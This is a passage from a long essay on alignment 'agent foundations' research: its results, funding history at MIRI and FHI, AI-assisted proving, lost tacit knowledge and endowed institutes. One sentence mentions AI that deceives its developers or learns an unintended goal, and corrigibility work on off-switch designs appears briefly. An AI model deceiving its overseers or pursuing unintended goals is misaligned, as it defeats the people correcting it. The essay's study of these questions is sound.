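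Ngo had a similar argument with readers of his first essay, *What just happened?* (2026). One reader thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said this about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands looks much like one that really is messy. He accepted that some subjects stay messy. Gillen argues, more practically, that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never observed, while AI developers still can't.

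The field's ideas have already influenced practice. Conceptual researchers described AI that deceives its developers or learns a goal other than the intended one, years before experimenters could look for either problem in trained models. Sceptics reply that these ideas were not theorems. The examples therefore support conceptual research in general more than the mathematical part of it.

A theory that did describe real systems might also help people build more powerful ones. One reader suggested to Ngo that the mathematical theory of utility had probably sped up reinforcement learning by giving it a clear notion of reward. Ngo believes that agent foundations helps alignment much more than it helps AI progress in general, but acknowledged that he still had to explain why.

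### What has the field produced since logical induction?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a longtime alignment researcher formerly at MIRI, had been out of the field for a couple of years when he joined the forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026). He estimated that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would still not come close to solving alignment. Another participant thought many of the problems in agent foundations were either badly defined or too hard to make progress on, and a working mathematician agreed.

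The main results since 2016 are more mixed. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of a calculation wherever that calculation takes place. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and each can cooperate or betray the other. Each gains by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Causal decision theory, a standard rival, recommends betrayal because neither player can affect the other's move. Functional decision theory recommends cooperation because both players run the same calculation and will get the same answer.

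To apply the theory in general, an agent must ask what would happen if its calculation gave a different answer, although a calculation can only give one. There is no agreed way to make sense of that question, and it was cited in the forum discussion as an example of a badly defined problem. After talking to a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously, Dewey became fairly sure that it was a very significant step forward in philosophy. Few other philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social and communication problems. He thought the same explanation was less likely for agent foundations as a whole, because his technical advisers understood the work and were still unimpressed.

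Garrabrant's finite factored sets (2021) are a way to infer from statistics which of two things came first. Suppose a noisy line carries a stream of ones and zeros and flips one digit in ten at random. If 90% of the digits sent are ones, then half of the zeros that arrive are flipped ones, but only about 1% of the ones that arrive are flipped zeros. So the flips are correlated with the digit that arrives but not with the digit that was sent. Under Garrabrant's method, this difference implies that the sent digit came first.

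The usual methods for inferring causes start with variables that somebody has chosen. Garrabrant's method can consider any way of dividing up the possibilities. In 2024, he, Sam Eisenstat and others developed it into factored space models, which can relate descriptions at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the objects in it. These models could help researchers find a network's concepts in its internal activity, but so far they have mostly led to more theory.

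Infra-Bayesianism is closer to ordinary machine learning. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions, while a standard Bayesian agent uses one, and it plans for the worst case in the set. It can learn and rely on the fact that every second digit in a sequence is zero without assuming anything about the others. A real agent needs something like this because the world is too big for it to model completely. In 2025 Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it is learning. UK AISI has since included a problem based on Kosoy's work in its list of problems for outside researchers.

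Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, concerns how an agent should organise what it knows into concepts. A good scheme is like a filing system that takes up little space and lets the agent answer each question by opening only a few files. Eisenstat proved that, under certain conditions, two agents with good schemes will have roughly matching concepts. If trained models meet those conditions, people may be able to translate a model's concepts into their own. Gillen's team at Resolution is building on this work.

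Nayebi's proof about corrigibility is the most direct progress on one of MIRI's original problems, but it doesn't include a method for building the required values into a large model.

The field has therefore kept producing new mathematics, but it has been used mainly by other theorists. One early contributor commented on Ngo's essay that agent foundations has little connection to the AI now in development. The contributor, whose result underlies a paper on how programs can cooperate after reading each other's code, still loves the subject as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but doesn't want to oversell it.

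The record of agent foundations would count more heavily against it if many people had worked in the field. By the headcount of technical researchers, it has usually had between 8 and 18 full-time researchers, or perhaps 100 to 150 person-years of work over a decade. Altair would like the field to have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had when they made their great discoveries. The small number of researchers is a reasonable answer to the charge of failure, but a funder would need some other reason to expect success.

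### Did people lose confidence before the money went?

If researchers and funders turned against agent foundations only after its money dried up, their arguments might have been excuses. The cases that can be dated point the other way:

| When | Change of mind | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Christiano favours aligning ordinary machine learning | MIRI's income is rising |
| 2017 | Dewey gives the theory a 10% chance of helping significantly | Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and gives it $3.75 million later in 2017 |
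| 2020 | Soares and Yudkowsky lose hope in MIRI's engineering programme | Open Philanthropy makes its largest award to MIRI, $7.7 million |
| 2021–22 | MIRI's leaders look for a better plan than their existing research | MIRI receives a record $25.8 million in 2021 |
| About 2024 | Benson-Tilsen leaves the field | MIRI is living on its reserves, and its former researchers are looking for grants |
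| About 2024 | Ngo takes up agent foundations | The same |

Only Benson-Tilsen's departure came when money was short, and the reasons Benson-Tilsen gave were about how hard the problem was. Yudkowsky may have despaired even earlier, before Open Philanthropy had given MIRI anything. A reader of Ngo's essay recalled an interview in which Yudkowsky said he did his crying in 2015, which the reader took to mean that Yudkowsky already expected superintelligence to arrive before a solution to alignment.

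Ngo changed his mind in the opposite direction. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, when he worked as an engineer, a philosophy student, a forecaster and a governance researcher. He took it up without a strong background in mathematics, at about the time MIRI let its agent foundations team go, so he is very unlikely to have done it for the money. He admits that he now has a stake in defending the field.

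His account suggests that money may have affected opinions less directly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. MIRI's income was growing, but its share of these grants was only about 9%. Ngo thinks this division shaped what people came to see as alignment research. He also criticises Dewey for counting the lack of support among AI researchers against the theory, since most of them did not yet take the risks of AGI seriously. If funding attracts supporters, a funder who gives less to a field because it has few supporters helps to keep their number low.

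But academics took up other ideas that MIRI had promoted. As Dewey pointed out, researchers at Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility and how to specify human values, although both ideas came with the same unfamiliar writing style and worries about AGI. Prejudice against MIRI therefore can't fully explain why academics didn't take up the more abstract theory. Dewey's advisers had also formed their low opinion of the theory in 2016, before most of that money was given out.

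Because other funders were likely to neglect the field, Dewey thought a 10% chance justified keeping it at about its existing size. That would give people time to find out if he was wrong. By that reasoning, agent foundations should have stayed small while the rest of alignment research grew. This is roughly what happened until 2024, when MIRI stopped supporting its agent foundations team.

### What changes when AI can prove theorems?

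A theorist has to find good definitions and then prove what follows from them. In 2026, AI systems became able to do much of the proving. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge, First Proof, that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their models. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that by August, models were solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars of computing.

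Several mathematicians responded that proofs had never been the main difficulty. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem of his that he knew was true and easy to prove as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. Collas calls theorems and proofs a residue of mathematics and says its real product is human understanding. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) highlights a similar point from the creators of First Proof, that most research is working out what the question is.

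This matters especially in agent foundations, where finding the right concepts takes much of the time. Suppose a theory would take 30 years, with 18 spent on definitions and 12 on proofs. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, the theory still takes about 18 years. But theorists often find out what is wrong with a definition by seeing what follows from it. If faster proofs also halve the time spent on definitions, the total falls to about nine years, which is still too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

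Early reports from theorists on using AI models in their research are cautious. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that they tried giving tasks to a model about once a day. It worked best as an improved search engine and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything new, it was almost always useless, because it strung relevant-sounding words together in ways that made no sense. The researcher later said newer models had greatly sped up their programming, but was still undecided about whether the models helped with theory.

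Pixton (2026) was slightly more positive in *LLMs in math 2026* in August. He thought this was the year AI began, on balance, to improve his understanding of mathematics, but the effect was still fairly small. Abram Demski has also found recent models a real help with his research.

Some of the earlier complaints may be out of date. A participant in *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?* thought AI could help with the theory of agents that build and trust successors if it stopped making up false proofs. A proof-checking program solves most of that problem, because it rejects any proof with a gap. Another participant saw no sign that AI could invent something like logical induction. A proof checker doesn't help with that, because it cannot evaluate definitions.

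The ease of proving theorems with AI can support opposite conclusions about who should do the conceptual work. Resolution's founders want more experienced human theorists. They plan to bring together people with good judgement about which theorems are worth proving, let them direct AI systems, and collect data so the systems can learn the same judgement. On this view, a person who can ask the right question is much more valuable than before, because AI can answer it so quickly.

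Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. He would start there, and use a great deal of this automated research to help automate conceptual research safely. If this succeeds soon, AI may find definitions much faster than a theorist who spends the next five years looking for them. But somebody would still have to recognise a good definition when an AI proposed one, and Carlsmith considers conceptual research the hardest kind to evaluate. His plan would therefore need at least some people with a theorist's judgement, even if AI did most of the work.

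AI can already suggest many research questions. Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems for a survey that invites mathematicians into AI safety, and its author has put them online for others to work on. Mathematicians who have time for new problems may welcome the list. According to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, many mathematicians fear for their jobs, and senior researchers are leaving for AI companies.

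Benson-Tilsen doubts that these mathematicians would help much with alignment. In his experience, pointing people at the parts of the problem that matter doesn't work, because few will stay with an unresolved question for years. He would rather they worked on ways to increase human intelligence. The mathematician who started the discussion only wanted to persuade colleagues to hear the arguments about AI risk before accepting a job at an AI company.

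## What knowledge is lost when a research group disbands?

If AI systems take over more of the proving, theorists will contribute mainly their judgement about which definitions are worth pursuing and which attractive ideas have already failed. Researchers write down little of this. When a group breaks up, its papers remain and its members usually find other work, but they may not pass on the knowledge they shared in conversation.

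The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, and said that "we can know more than we can tell". A pianist, for example, relies on many small movements that she couldn't list, and she will stumble if she tries to attend to each one while playing.

### Lasers that would not work

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the best-known study of tacit knowledge in science, traced how laboratories learned to build a gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser early in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. It ran at atmospheric pressure, and nobody else had got such a laser to work above about half that pressure. Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them and at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

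Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned how by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked at one. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Collins later described a common mistake in building the laser to Physics Today. The wire between a large capacitor and the upper electrode had to be short. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire had too much inductance, a resistance to rapid changes in current.

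Even the experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossibly difficult, but an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of what the papers left out could have been written down. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to giving visitors true but incomplete information. Better papers can supply such details. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result.

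In other cases the gap lasted much longer. Physicists at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating. Western laboratories could not match the result for about twenty years, until 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes this partly to missing know-how.

Collins believed that pure theory depends on tacit rules too. Even a schoolchild solving an equation has to know when two x's mean the same thing, and nobody could write out all the rules for that. But he studied experimenters because their skills are easier to observe, and admitted that he did not know how to study theorists directly.

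### What mathematicians leave out of their papers

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the real product of mathematics is human understanding. He wrote that a specialist can often explain a new proof to a close colleague in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour in a lecture and fills a paper of 15 or 20 pages that other specialists need hours or days to read. People draw, gesture and interrupt in conversation, but to write a paper they have to translate their ideas into symbols, which readers then have to translate back.

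A group that talks regularly can preserve ideas for years even if its papers record something rather different. Newcomers who rely on the papers read them more literally, and the formalism gradually replaces the thinking behind it.

Thurston had seen mathematicians leave a field. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out". He did not think the subject was exhausted, but his papers assumed background that few readers had, and he had left little for others to gain credit by proving. By 1994, he thought few people understood the field as it had stood at its height.

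In his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent most of his effort explaining how he thought. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He was slow to publish proofs, which left others room to contribute, and that field thrived.

Thurston had a stake in the debate. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, he was answering a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticised speculative mathematics and used his incompletely published work as an example. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that he had avoided the main issue, the need for a proof in the written record. They had a point, because results that exist mainly in experts' heads are the ones a field can lose.

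If Thurston is right about papers, MIRI had some reason in 2016 to doubt that Open Philanthropy's reviewers could judge its results from the papers alone. But a group whose results were unimportant could have said the same.

### What happens to the people left behind

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) estimated how the sudden deaths of 112 leading life scientists, all still active in research, affected their co-authors' output. It followed 5,267 pairs of a deceased scientist and a surviving co-author, and compared the survivors with similar co-authors of scientists who had not died. The survivors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

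The fall was steeper for survivors whose research was closest in subject to the dead scientist's, but no steeper if the scientist had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main source of grants. The survivors therefore seem to have missed the scientist's ideas more than his or her influence. They still had all the published papers, so the papers were not a full substitute for the scientist. But the estimate also includes the loss of ideas the scientist would have had later, so it does not measure tacit knowledge alone.

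When an institute closes, its researchers may no longer be there to teach. The closest parallel with good data is the Nazi purge of German universities. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed 41 mathematics professors, 18.3% of the total, most of them because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used this difference to estimate how much doctoral students depend on the people around them. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could hardly keep supervising their students from abroad.

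Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its members. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

Established scientists depended much less on their departments. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of their local colleagues did not affect their output, but the quality of their co-authors, wherever they were based, affected it a great deal.

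If alignment research is similar, the end of a group does less harm to its experienced members than to the people who would have learned from them. Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat could stay in touch after they left MIRI, and two years later they were colleagues again. In the meantime, someone new to agent foundations had no established team to join and learn from. The comparison is loose because the German students had professors for years, while most newcomers to alignment have had a mentor for only a few weeks.

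### When newcomers do better

Losing a leading figure can also open a field to other researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose leading scientist had survived. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these areas, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the outsiders made up for the whole decline within five years.

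The outsiders' additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They dealt with the area's central questions but drew on newer ideas and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. The economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a prominent person. Fewer outsiders entered the area if it was tight-knit, or if the scientist's collaborators had influence over grants and journals.

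The same may not happen in agent foundations. The economists warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations has also never had more than about 18 full-time researchers, so few outsiders are close enough to the field to step in. Specialists in learning theory and complexity theory have entered alignment since MIRI's team disbanded, and most use their own methods instead of building on MIRI's. But large new grants attracted them, and nobody has shown that MIRI's presence had kept them away.

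### Saving the enormous theorem

For a long time, there was a risk that everyone who understood the proof of one famous theorem would die, leaving a proof that nobody understood. In mathematics, a group describes the symmetries of something, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. The theorem gives the complete list of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

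Hardly anyone could follow the whole proof. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker) treats the proof as an example of how much mathematicians rely on trust and consensus across generations. The specialists were growing old and had few successors. Four of them wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared in 2015 to a student's study guide. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described a group of mathematicians partway through rewriting the proof itself.

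In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues followed the original proof and gave the agents an initial plan that drew on 139 papers and books.

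The work turned up 34 notable places where the published argument needed repair. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that in the most serious one, the theorem was true but its published proof was wrong. The repair drew on living experts as well as their papers. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that Axiom fixed the 1986 proof with help from Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the four specialists who had written the overview, using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

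Checking the proof no longer depends on those experts. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check in fifty years, even if the experts have died by then. But people still have to understand what the code states. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the statement doesn't exclude it. For the finite simple groups, the crucial definitions are about 5,600 lines long. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem from them.

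A computer-checked proof doesn't preserve the reasons for its strategy. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group by taking a symmetry in it that undoes itself when applied twice, and studying the symmetries that can be applied before or after it with the same result. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every simple group outside the most basic family contains such a self-undoing symmetry, which showed that the approach could work in general. A computer can confirm each step of this approach without any record of why Brauer recommended it or what others tried and abandoned. Mathematicians know his reasons because he gave them in a public lecture and later writers repeated them.

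Thurston saw the same desire for reasons in the reaction to the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. He thought the mathematicians who objected did so because they wanted to understand the result, not because they doubted it.

A rescue like Axiom's would only partly help alignment. Axiom's agents started from thousands of published pages. Agent foundations has few proofs long enough to risk being forgotten. A theorist in the field most needs to know why earlier researchers rejected a definition, and if they never wrote the reasons down, AI agents have nothing to recover them from.

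### What MIRI and FHI left in writing

MIRI's written record is very uneven. Garrabrant's history of logical induction describes his failed attempts, and the corrigibility paper shows exactly how one design for an off switch fails. A newcomer can learn from both without meeting anyone involved.

Little is public about the engineering programme MIRI began in 2017 beyond its general aims and the verdict that it had largely failed. MIRI's total spending from 2017 to 2020, including this programme, was nearly $20 million. Someone looking for an alternative to gradient descent today would learn very little from the public record about which ideas MIRI tried or where each one failed. Former staff may remember, and MIRI may have kept internal notes, but neither helps a researcher with no connection to MIRI.

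Repeating old mistakes can waste a large share of such a small field's time. If five newcomers each spent six months on an idea that somebody had already ruled out, together they would lose two and a half years of work, nearly a third of what the 8 full-time researchers in the 2025 headcount could do in a year.

But a record of failure can also discourage people from trying something that would have worked. Collins reports that Canadians built the first TEA laser despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work. A bare verdict like "largely failed" can have the same effect. If researchers explain why an approach failed, a later reader can judge whether the reason still applies.

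In agent foundations, several people who could explain this kind of know-how are still working. Three of them are at Resolution, but the team there has not yet taken on juniors. Others who could teach it, such as Soares, Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen, have mostly turned to other things. AFFINE's seminar was one of the few recent attempts to pass it on in person.

At FHI, much of the research happened in conversation. Ough describes a central room ringed with whiteboards, which staff called the "whiteboard panopticon". There they sketched ideas about making AI safe, how an interstellar war might go, and what music would be like with more than one dimension of time. One researcher was briefly overjoyed because he thought he had solved AI safety. Ough does not record the idea or who found the mistake, and the next person to have the same idea would need to know both.

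FHI lost the room when it moved to a new building after the worst of the pandemic, before the institute closed. Much of what staff did write down stayed in private documents.

Many of FHI's ideas reached print. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar there, has compiled a list of concepts that its staff helped develop. One is the information hazard, which is true information that could do harm if it spread. Another is the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each take a risky step alone. If ten people independently judge whether to publish something dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65%. Anyone can learn such ideas from a paper, but it is harder to learn how Bostrom's group came to notice these problems.

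Almost everything known about these conversations comes from former staff, who may be fond of their old institute or, in a few cases, angry with it. Carla Cremer, for example, thought that much of the research was poor. If she is right, less was lost. Nobody has compared the output of FHI's or MIRI's researchers before and after they left with that of similar researchers elsewhere, and with so few people the comparison would be very imprecise.

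Dispersal was also part of FHI's purpose. Sandberg describes its method as growing neglected topics in a greenhouse and moving each one out once it could survive. The project that became AI Impacts, for example, began at the institute. In 2006 FHI's staff helped start the blog that led to LessWrong, the forum where much agent foundations research still appears. Former members now work at the leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies. At a gathering in an Oxford pub, which they call FHI's wake, Toby Ord told them that the institute's offspring were alive and well. He thought that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right.

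He may well be right about AI governance, since GovAI took over a whole team that already worked together. No organization did the same for FHI's conceptual alignment researchers, who left one at a time over many years, several of them for experimental work. A student who wanted to learn from them today would have to find each of them separately.

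## Could an endowed institute keep this research going?

Theorists pass on their know-how by working together for years, so one way to preserve it is to give them an institution that never runs out of money. Some research institutes come close because they are funded by an endowment. Donors give a large sum, the institute invests it, and each year it spends only a small share, called the payout. As long as the investments earn at least that much after inflation, the endowment keeps its value and can pay for research indefinitely.

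### What would it cost?

An institute with 15 researchers at $300,000 each, including overhead, would spend $4.5 million a year. To cover that by spending 4% of its endowment each year, it would need an endowment of $112.5 million.

A fund that paid the same 15 people for ten years and then closed could spend its capital as well as its returns. If its investments earned 4% a year above inflation, it would need, in millions of dollars:

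4.5 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 = 36.5

The other $76 million pays for everything after the tenth year. A donor could instead spend the whole $112.5 million in ten years and employ three times as many people.

| Plan | Money needed at the start | Researchers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $112.5 million | 15 | Indefinite |
| Fund that closes after 20 years | $61.2 million | 15 | 20 years |
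| Fund that closes after 10 years | $36.5 million | 15 | 10 years |
| Endowment-sized fund that closes after 10 years | $112.5 million | 46 | 10 years |

Real returns are less steady. If a market crash cut the endowment by 30%, a 4% payout would support only ten researchers. The risk is greater if the donor gives shares in an AI company. If the institute kept the shares and they lost 80% of their value, the payout would support three researchers.

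### Two institutes for theorists

The best-known endowed institute for theoretical research is the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, where Albert Einstein and Kurt Gödel worked. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded it in 1930 with a gift of $5 million. By June 2025 its endowment had reached $1.26 billion, according to its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants*.

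The endowment has grown through both investment returns and continued donations. In the year to June 2025, it earned about $88 million and received another $46 million in gifts, while the institute withdrew $62 million. Without the gifts, it would have grown by 2.2%, close to the rate of inflation. The institute spent 5.12% of its investments that year, more than the 4.84% it had planned. The withdrawal equaled about two-thirds of its operating expenses, while government grants brought in only $5.3 million.

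In 2022–23 the Institute for Advanced Study had 24 permanent faculty and 281 members and visiting scholars. The permanent faculty choose the visitors, as the institute's *Spotlight 2020–21* explains, and both groups are free to choose their own research. The institute therefore judges people mainly when it admits them. A professor there can spend ten years on one problem without needing a paper to keep the job. Visitors have this freedom only during their stay, and many must satisfy a hiring committee afterwards.

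The Perimeter Institute, which does theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario, has relied much more on governments. Mike Lazaridis, who founded the company that made the BlackBerry phone, gave it C$100 million in 2000, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Mix of Private and Public Funds That Built a Physics Powerhouse*. He had given C$150 million by 2008, when Research Money, a Canadian newsletter on science funding, estimated total private donations at more than C$200 million. The donations were going into an endowment.

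A $200 million endowment pays out $8 million a year at 4%. The Perimeter Institute was already planning to spend about $20 million a year in 2007, when its director, Howard Burton, told Research Money that its operating funds were about to run out. Canada's federal government then gave it $50 million. Ontario committed $50 million in each of 2006, 2011 and 2016, and $24 million in 2022, according to the institute. In 2019, governments still paid for more than half of its budget.

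Perimeter governs itself, so it can appoint people without a university's permission, but it has to persuade governments every few years that it deserves more money. Before the 2007 federal grant, Canada's research council for science and engineering commissioned an outside review of the institute's first five years. The reviewers gave it top marks and recommended more federal support.

Reviewing a whole institute every five years is much less likely to end long projects early than reviewing each researcher every year. Suppose half of all projects will never produce anything, and the rest have a 15% chance of a result each year. After five years, a single researcher has a 28% chance of having a result. If 15 researchers work on unrelated projects, the chance that at least one of them has a result is 99%. But if all their projects depend on the same idea, and there is a 50% chance that the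 idea will never produce anything, the chance falls to about 50%.

### Do secure researchers stop producing?

The physicist Richard Feynman thought total freedom was bad for people. In *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985), he recalls the great minds he saw at the Princeton institute in the 1940s, who had no classes to teach and no obligations. When they ran out of ideas, Feynman believed, they became guilty or depressed, and without contact with experimenters or questions from students, they had nothing to help them recover. Feynman's students often reminded him of problems he had given up on, and when his research was going badly, he could at least tell himself that he was teaching his class.

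Feynman was guessing at other people's state of mind, and his own story complicates the lesson. After the war, he taught at Cornell and for a long time could do no research. He recovered after the head of his laboratory told him that he was teaching well and that anything more was a matter of luck, a risk the university took when it hired him. Feynman stopped caring whether his work was important and began to play with physics again. He worked out the motion of a plate someone had thrown in the cafeteria, which eventually led to the work that won him a Nobel Prize. Teaching had not been enough to get him working again, because he also needed an employer that did not demand results, and an endowed institute can be one.

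An alignment institute could answer Feynman's objection by asking its researchers to spend part of the year teaching newcomers, who have few other places to learn.

There are better data on what happens to outstanding mathematicians after a great success. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) studied 47 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, which goes only to people under 40. They compared the winners with 43 mathematicians who had won other major prizes and whose early work was also highly cited. Both groups published three to four papers a year until the medal was decided. Afterwards, the medallists published 0.9 to 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected, a fall of roughly 20%. Their papers were also less likely to be among the most cited in mathematics, and they took on slightly fewer students.

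About half of the fall came from medallists trying unfamiliar subjects, often outside pure mathematics, where each paper takes longer. A funder might welcome some of this exploration. While alignment researchers are still looking for the right concepts, someone who explores for several years may be more useful than someone who keeps publishing on a familiar topic. But some of an institute's researchers might use their freedom to leave alignment altogether.

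If permanent posts had the same effect as the Fields Medal, an institute with 15 theorists would lose the equivalent of three people's papers, but this probably overstates the problem. The mathematicians in the comparison group were also eminent, and most presumably had permanent jobs, so the study measures the effect of fame and new opportunities more than that of security. Counting papers also misses most of what William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, did for his second field by explaining how he thought. A study of the Clark Medal, a similar prize in economics, found that winners became more productive, though Borjas and Doran suspect that this result is biased because economists can more easily tell in advance who is about to do good work.

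### What if one school of thought takes over?

When permanent staff choose their colleagues, they may choose people who think as they do. The history of the Fields Medal shows how much a single selector can matter. Borjas and Doran quote the mathematician Robert Langlands, who wrote that the committee considered Harish-Chandra for the 1958 medal. A forceful member associated him with Bourbaki, a French group that wanted to derive all of mathematics from general axioms. That member already considered one of the year's winners a Bourbakist and did not want two. Harish-Chandra never got the medal, although his style was very different from Bourbaki's.

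An institute for agent foundations would be especially vulnerable, because the field is tiny and many of its researchers learned it at MIRI or from MIRI's writings. Resolution's founders see a similar problem in AI companies, where they think most safety research "has collapsed into too few total bets". They worry the same could happen at Resolution, which is one reason they let each research director hire independently.

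The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which studies complex systems, has another safeguard. It combines a small resident faculty with a large network of researchers whose main jobs are elsewhere. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) recommends the Santa Fe Institute as a model for an institute on AI governance. An alignment institute could also give outsiders a vote on appointments and reserve some posts for people who reject its main approach.

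Too much variety is also a problem. Wallsten cites a study of six interdisciplinary university research centres, most of which worked as "loosely connected individuals" rather than as groups tackling a well-defined problem. A few theorists who share a problem but disagree about how to solve it would probably learn more from each other than 15 people with nothing in common.

Even a varied and independent institute may drift towards easier questions. After surveying existing AI governance bodies, Wallsten concluded that each did what it could measure and report, whether or not the problem required it. He calls this probably the hardest design problem for a new institute and knows of no clean solution. John Wentworth made a similar complaint about alignment researchers. An endowment would remove the outside pressure to choose easier problems, but researchers would still be tempted to choose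 them.

### Is there time for a perpetual fund?

If powerful AI arrives within ten years and settles the matter, most of an endowment will never fund useful research. Spending $112.5 million over ten years would pay for about 460 years of one person's work. An endowment of the same size supporting 15 researchers would take 31 years to fund as much work.

The better choice depends on how soon AGI is likely to make the work pointless. In MIRI's 2023 poll, the median estimate was nine years to AGI, which implies a chance of about 7.4% a year if the chance is constant. At that rate, the endowment would pay for about 200 person-years of useful work on average, and the ten-year fund for about 335. The endowment does better only if the yearly chance is below 3.8%, equivalent to a median of nearly 18 years.

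This calculation overstates the case for the ten-year fund, because it assumes that the fund could find 46 good theorists at once when the whole field has only a few dozen. Nate Soares also argued that some alignment research has to proceed one step at a time, so tripling the staff would not make it three times as fast. Someone who expects powerful AI soon might do better to pay 15 people for ten years and spend the remaining $76 million on something else.

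Resolution has chosen to spend quickly. Coefficient Giving has promised it $108 million, which would support about 14 researchers indefinitely at the costs in the example. With 60 staff at $300,000 each, the money would last six years, not counting computing costs. Resolution's founders point out that if superintelligence is only a few years away, separate groups that share ideas every six months will have very few chances to learn from each other.

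A long pause in AI development would reverse the argument for spending the money quickly. If governments agreed to the halt that MIRI is campaigning for, theorists might have decades to work, and a ten-year fund might close just when it became most useful. A donor who is unsure can fix the purpose of the money and let the trustees decide how fast to spend it. They could begin with a 4% payout and spend the capital faster if powerful AI seemed close. But they would have to decide early, because money released in the last year would be of little use to theoretical work that develops slowly.

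### Which rules would have helped FHI and MIRI?

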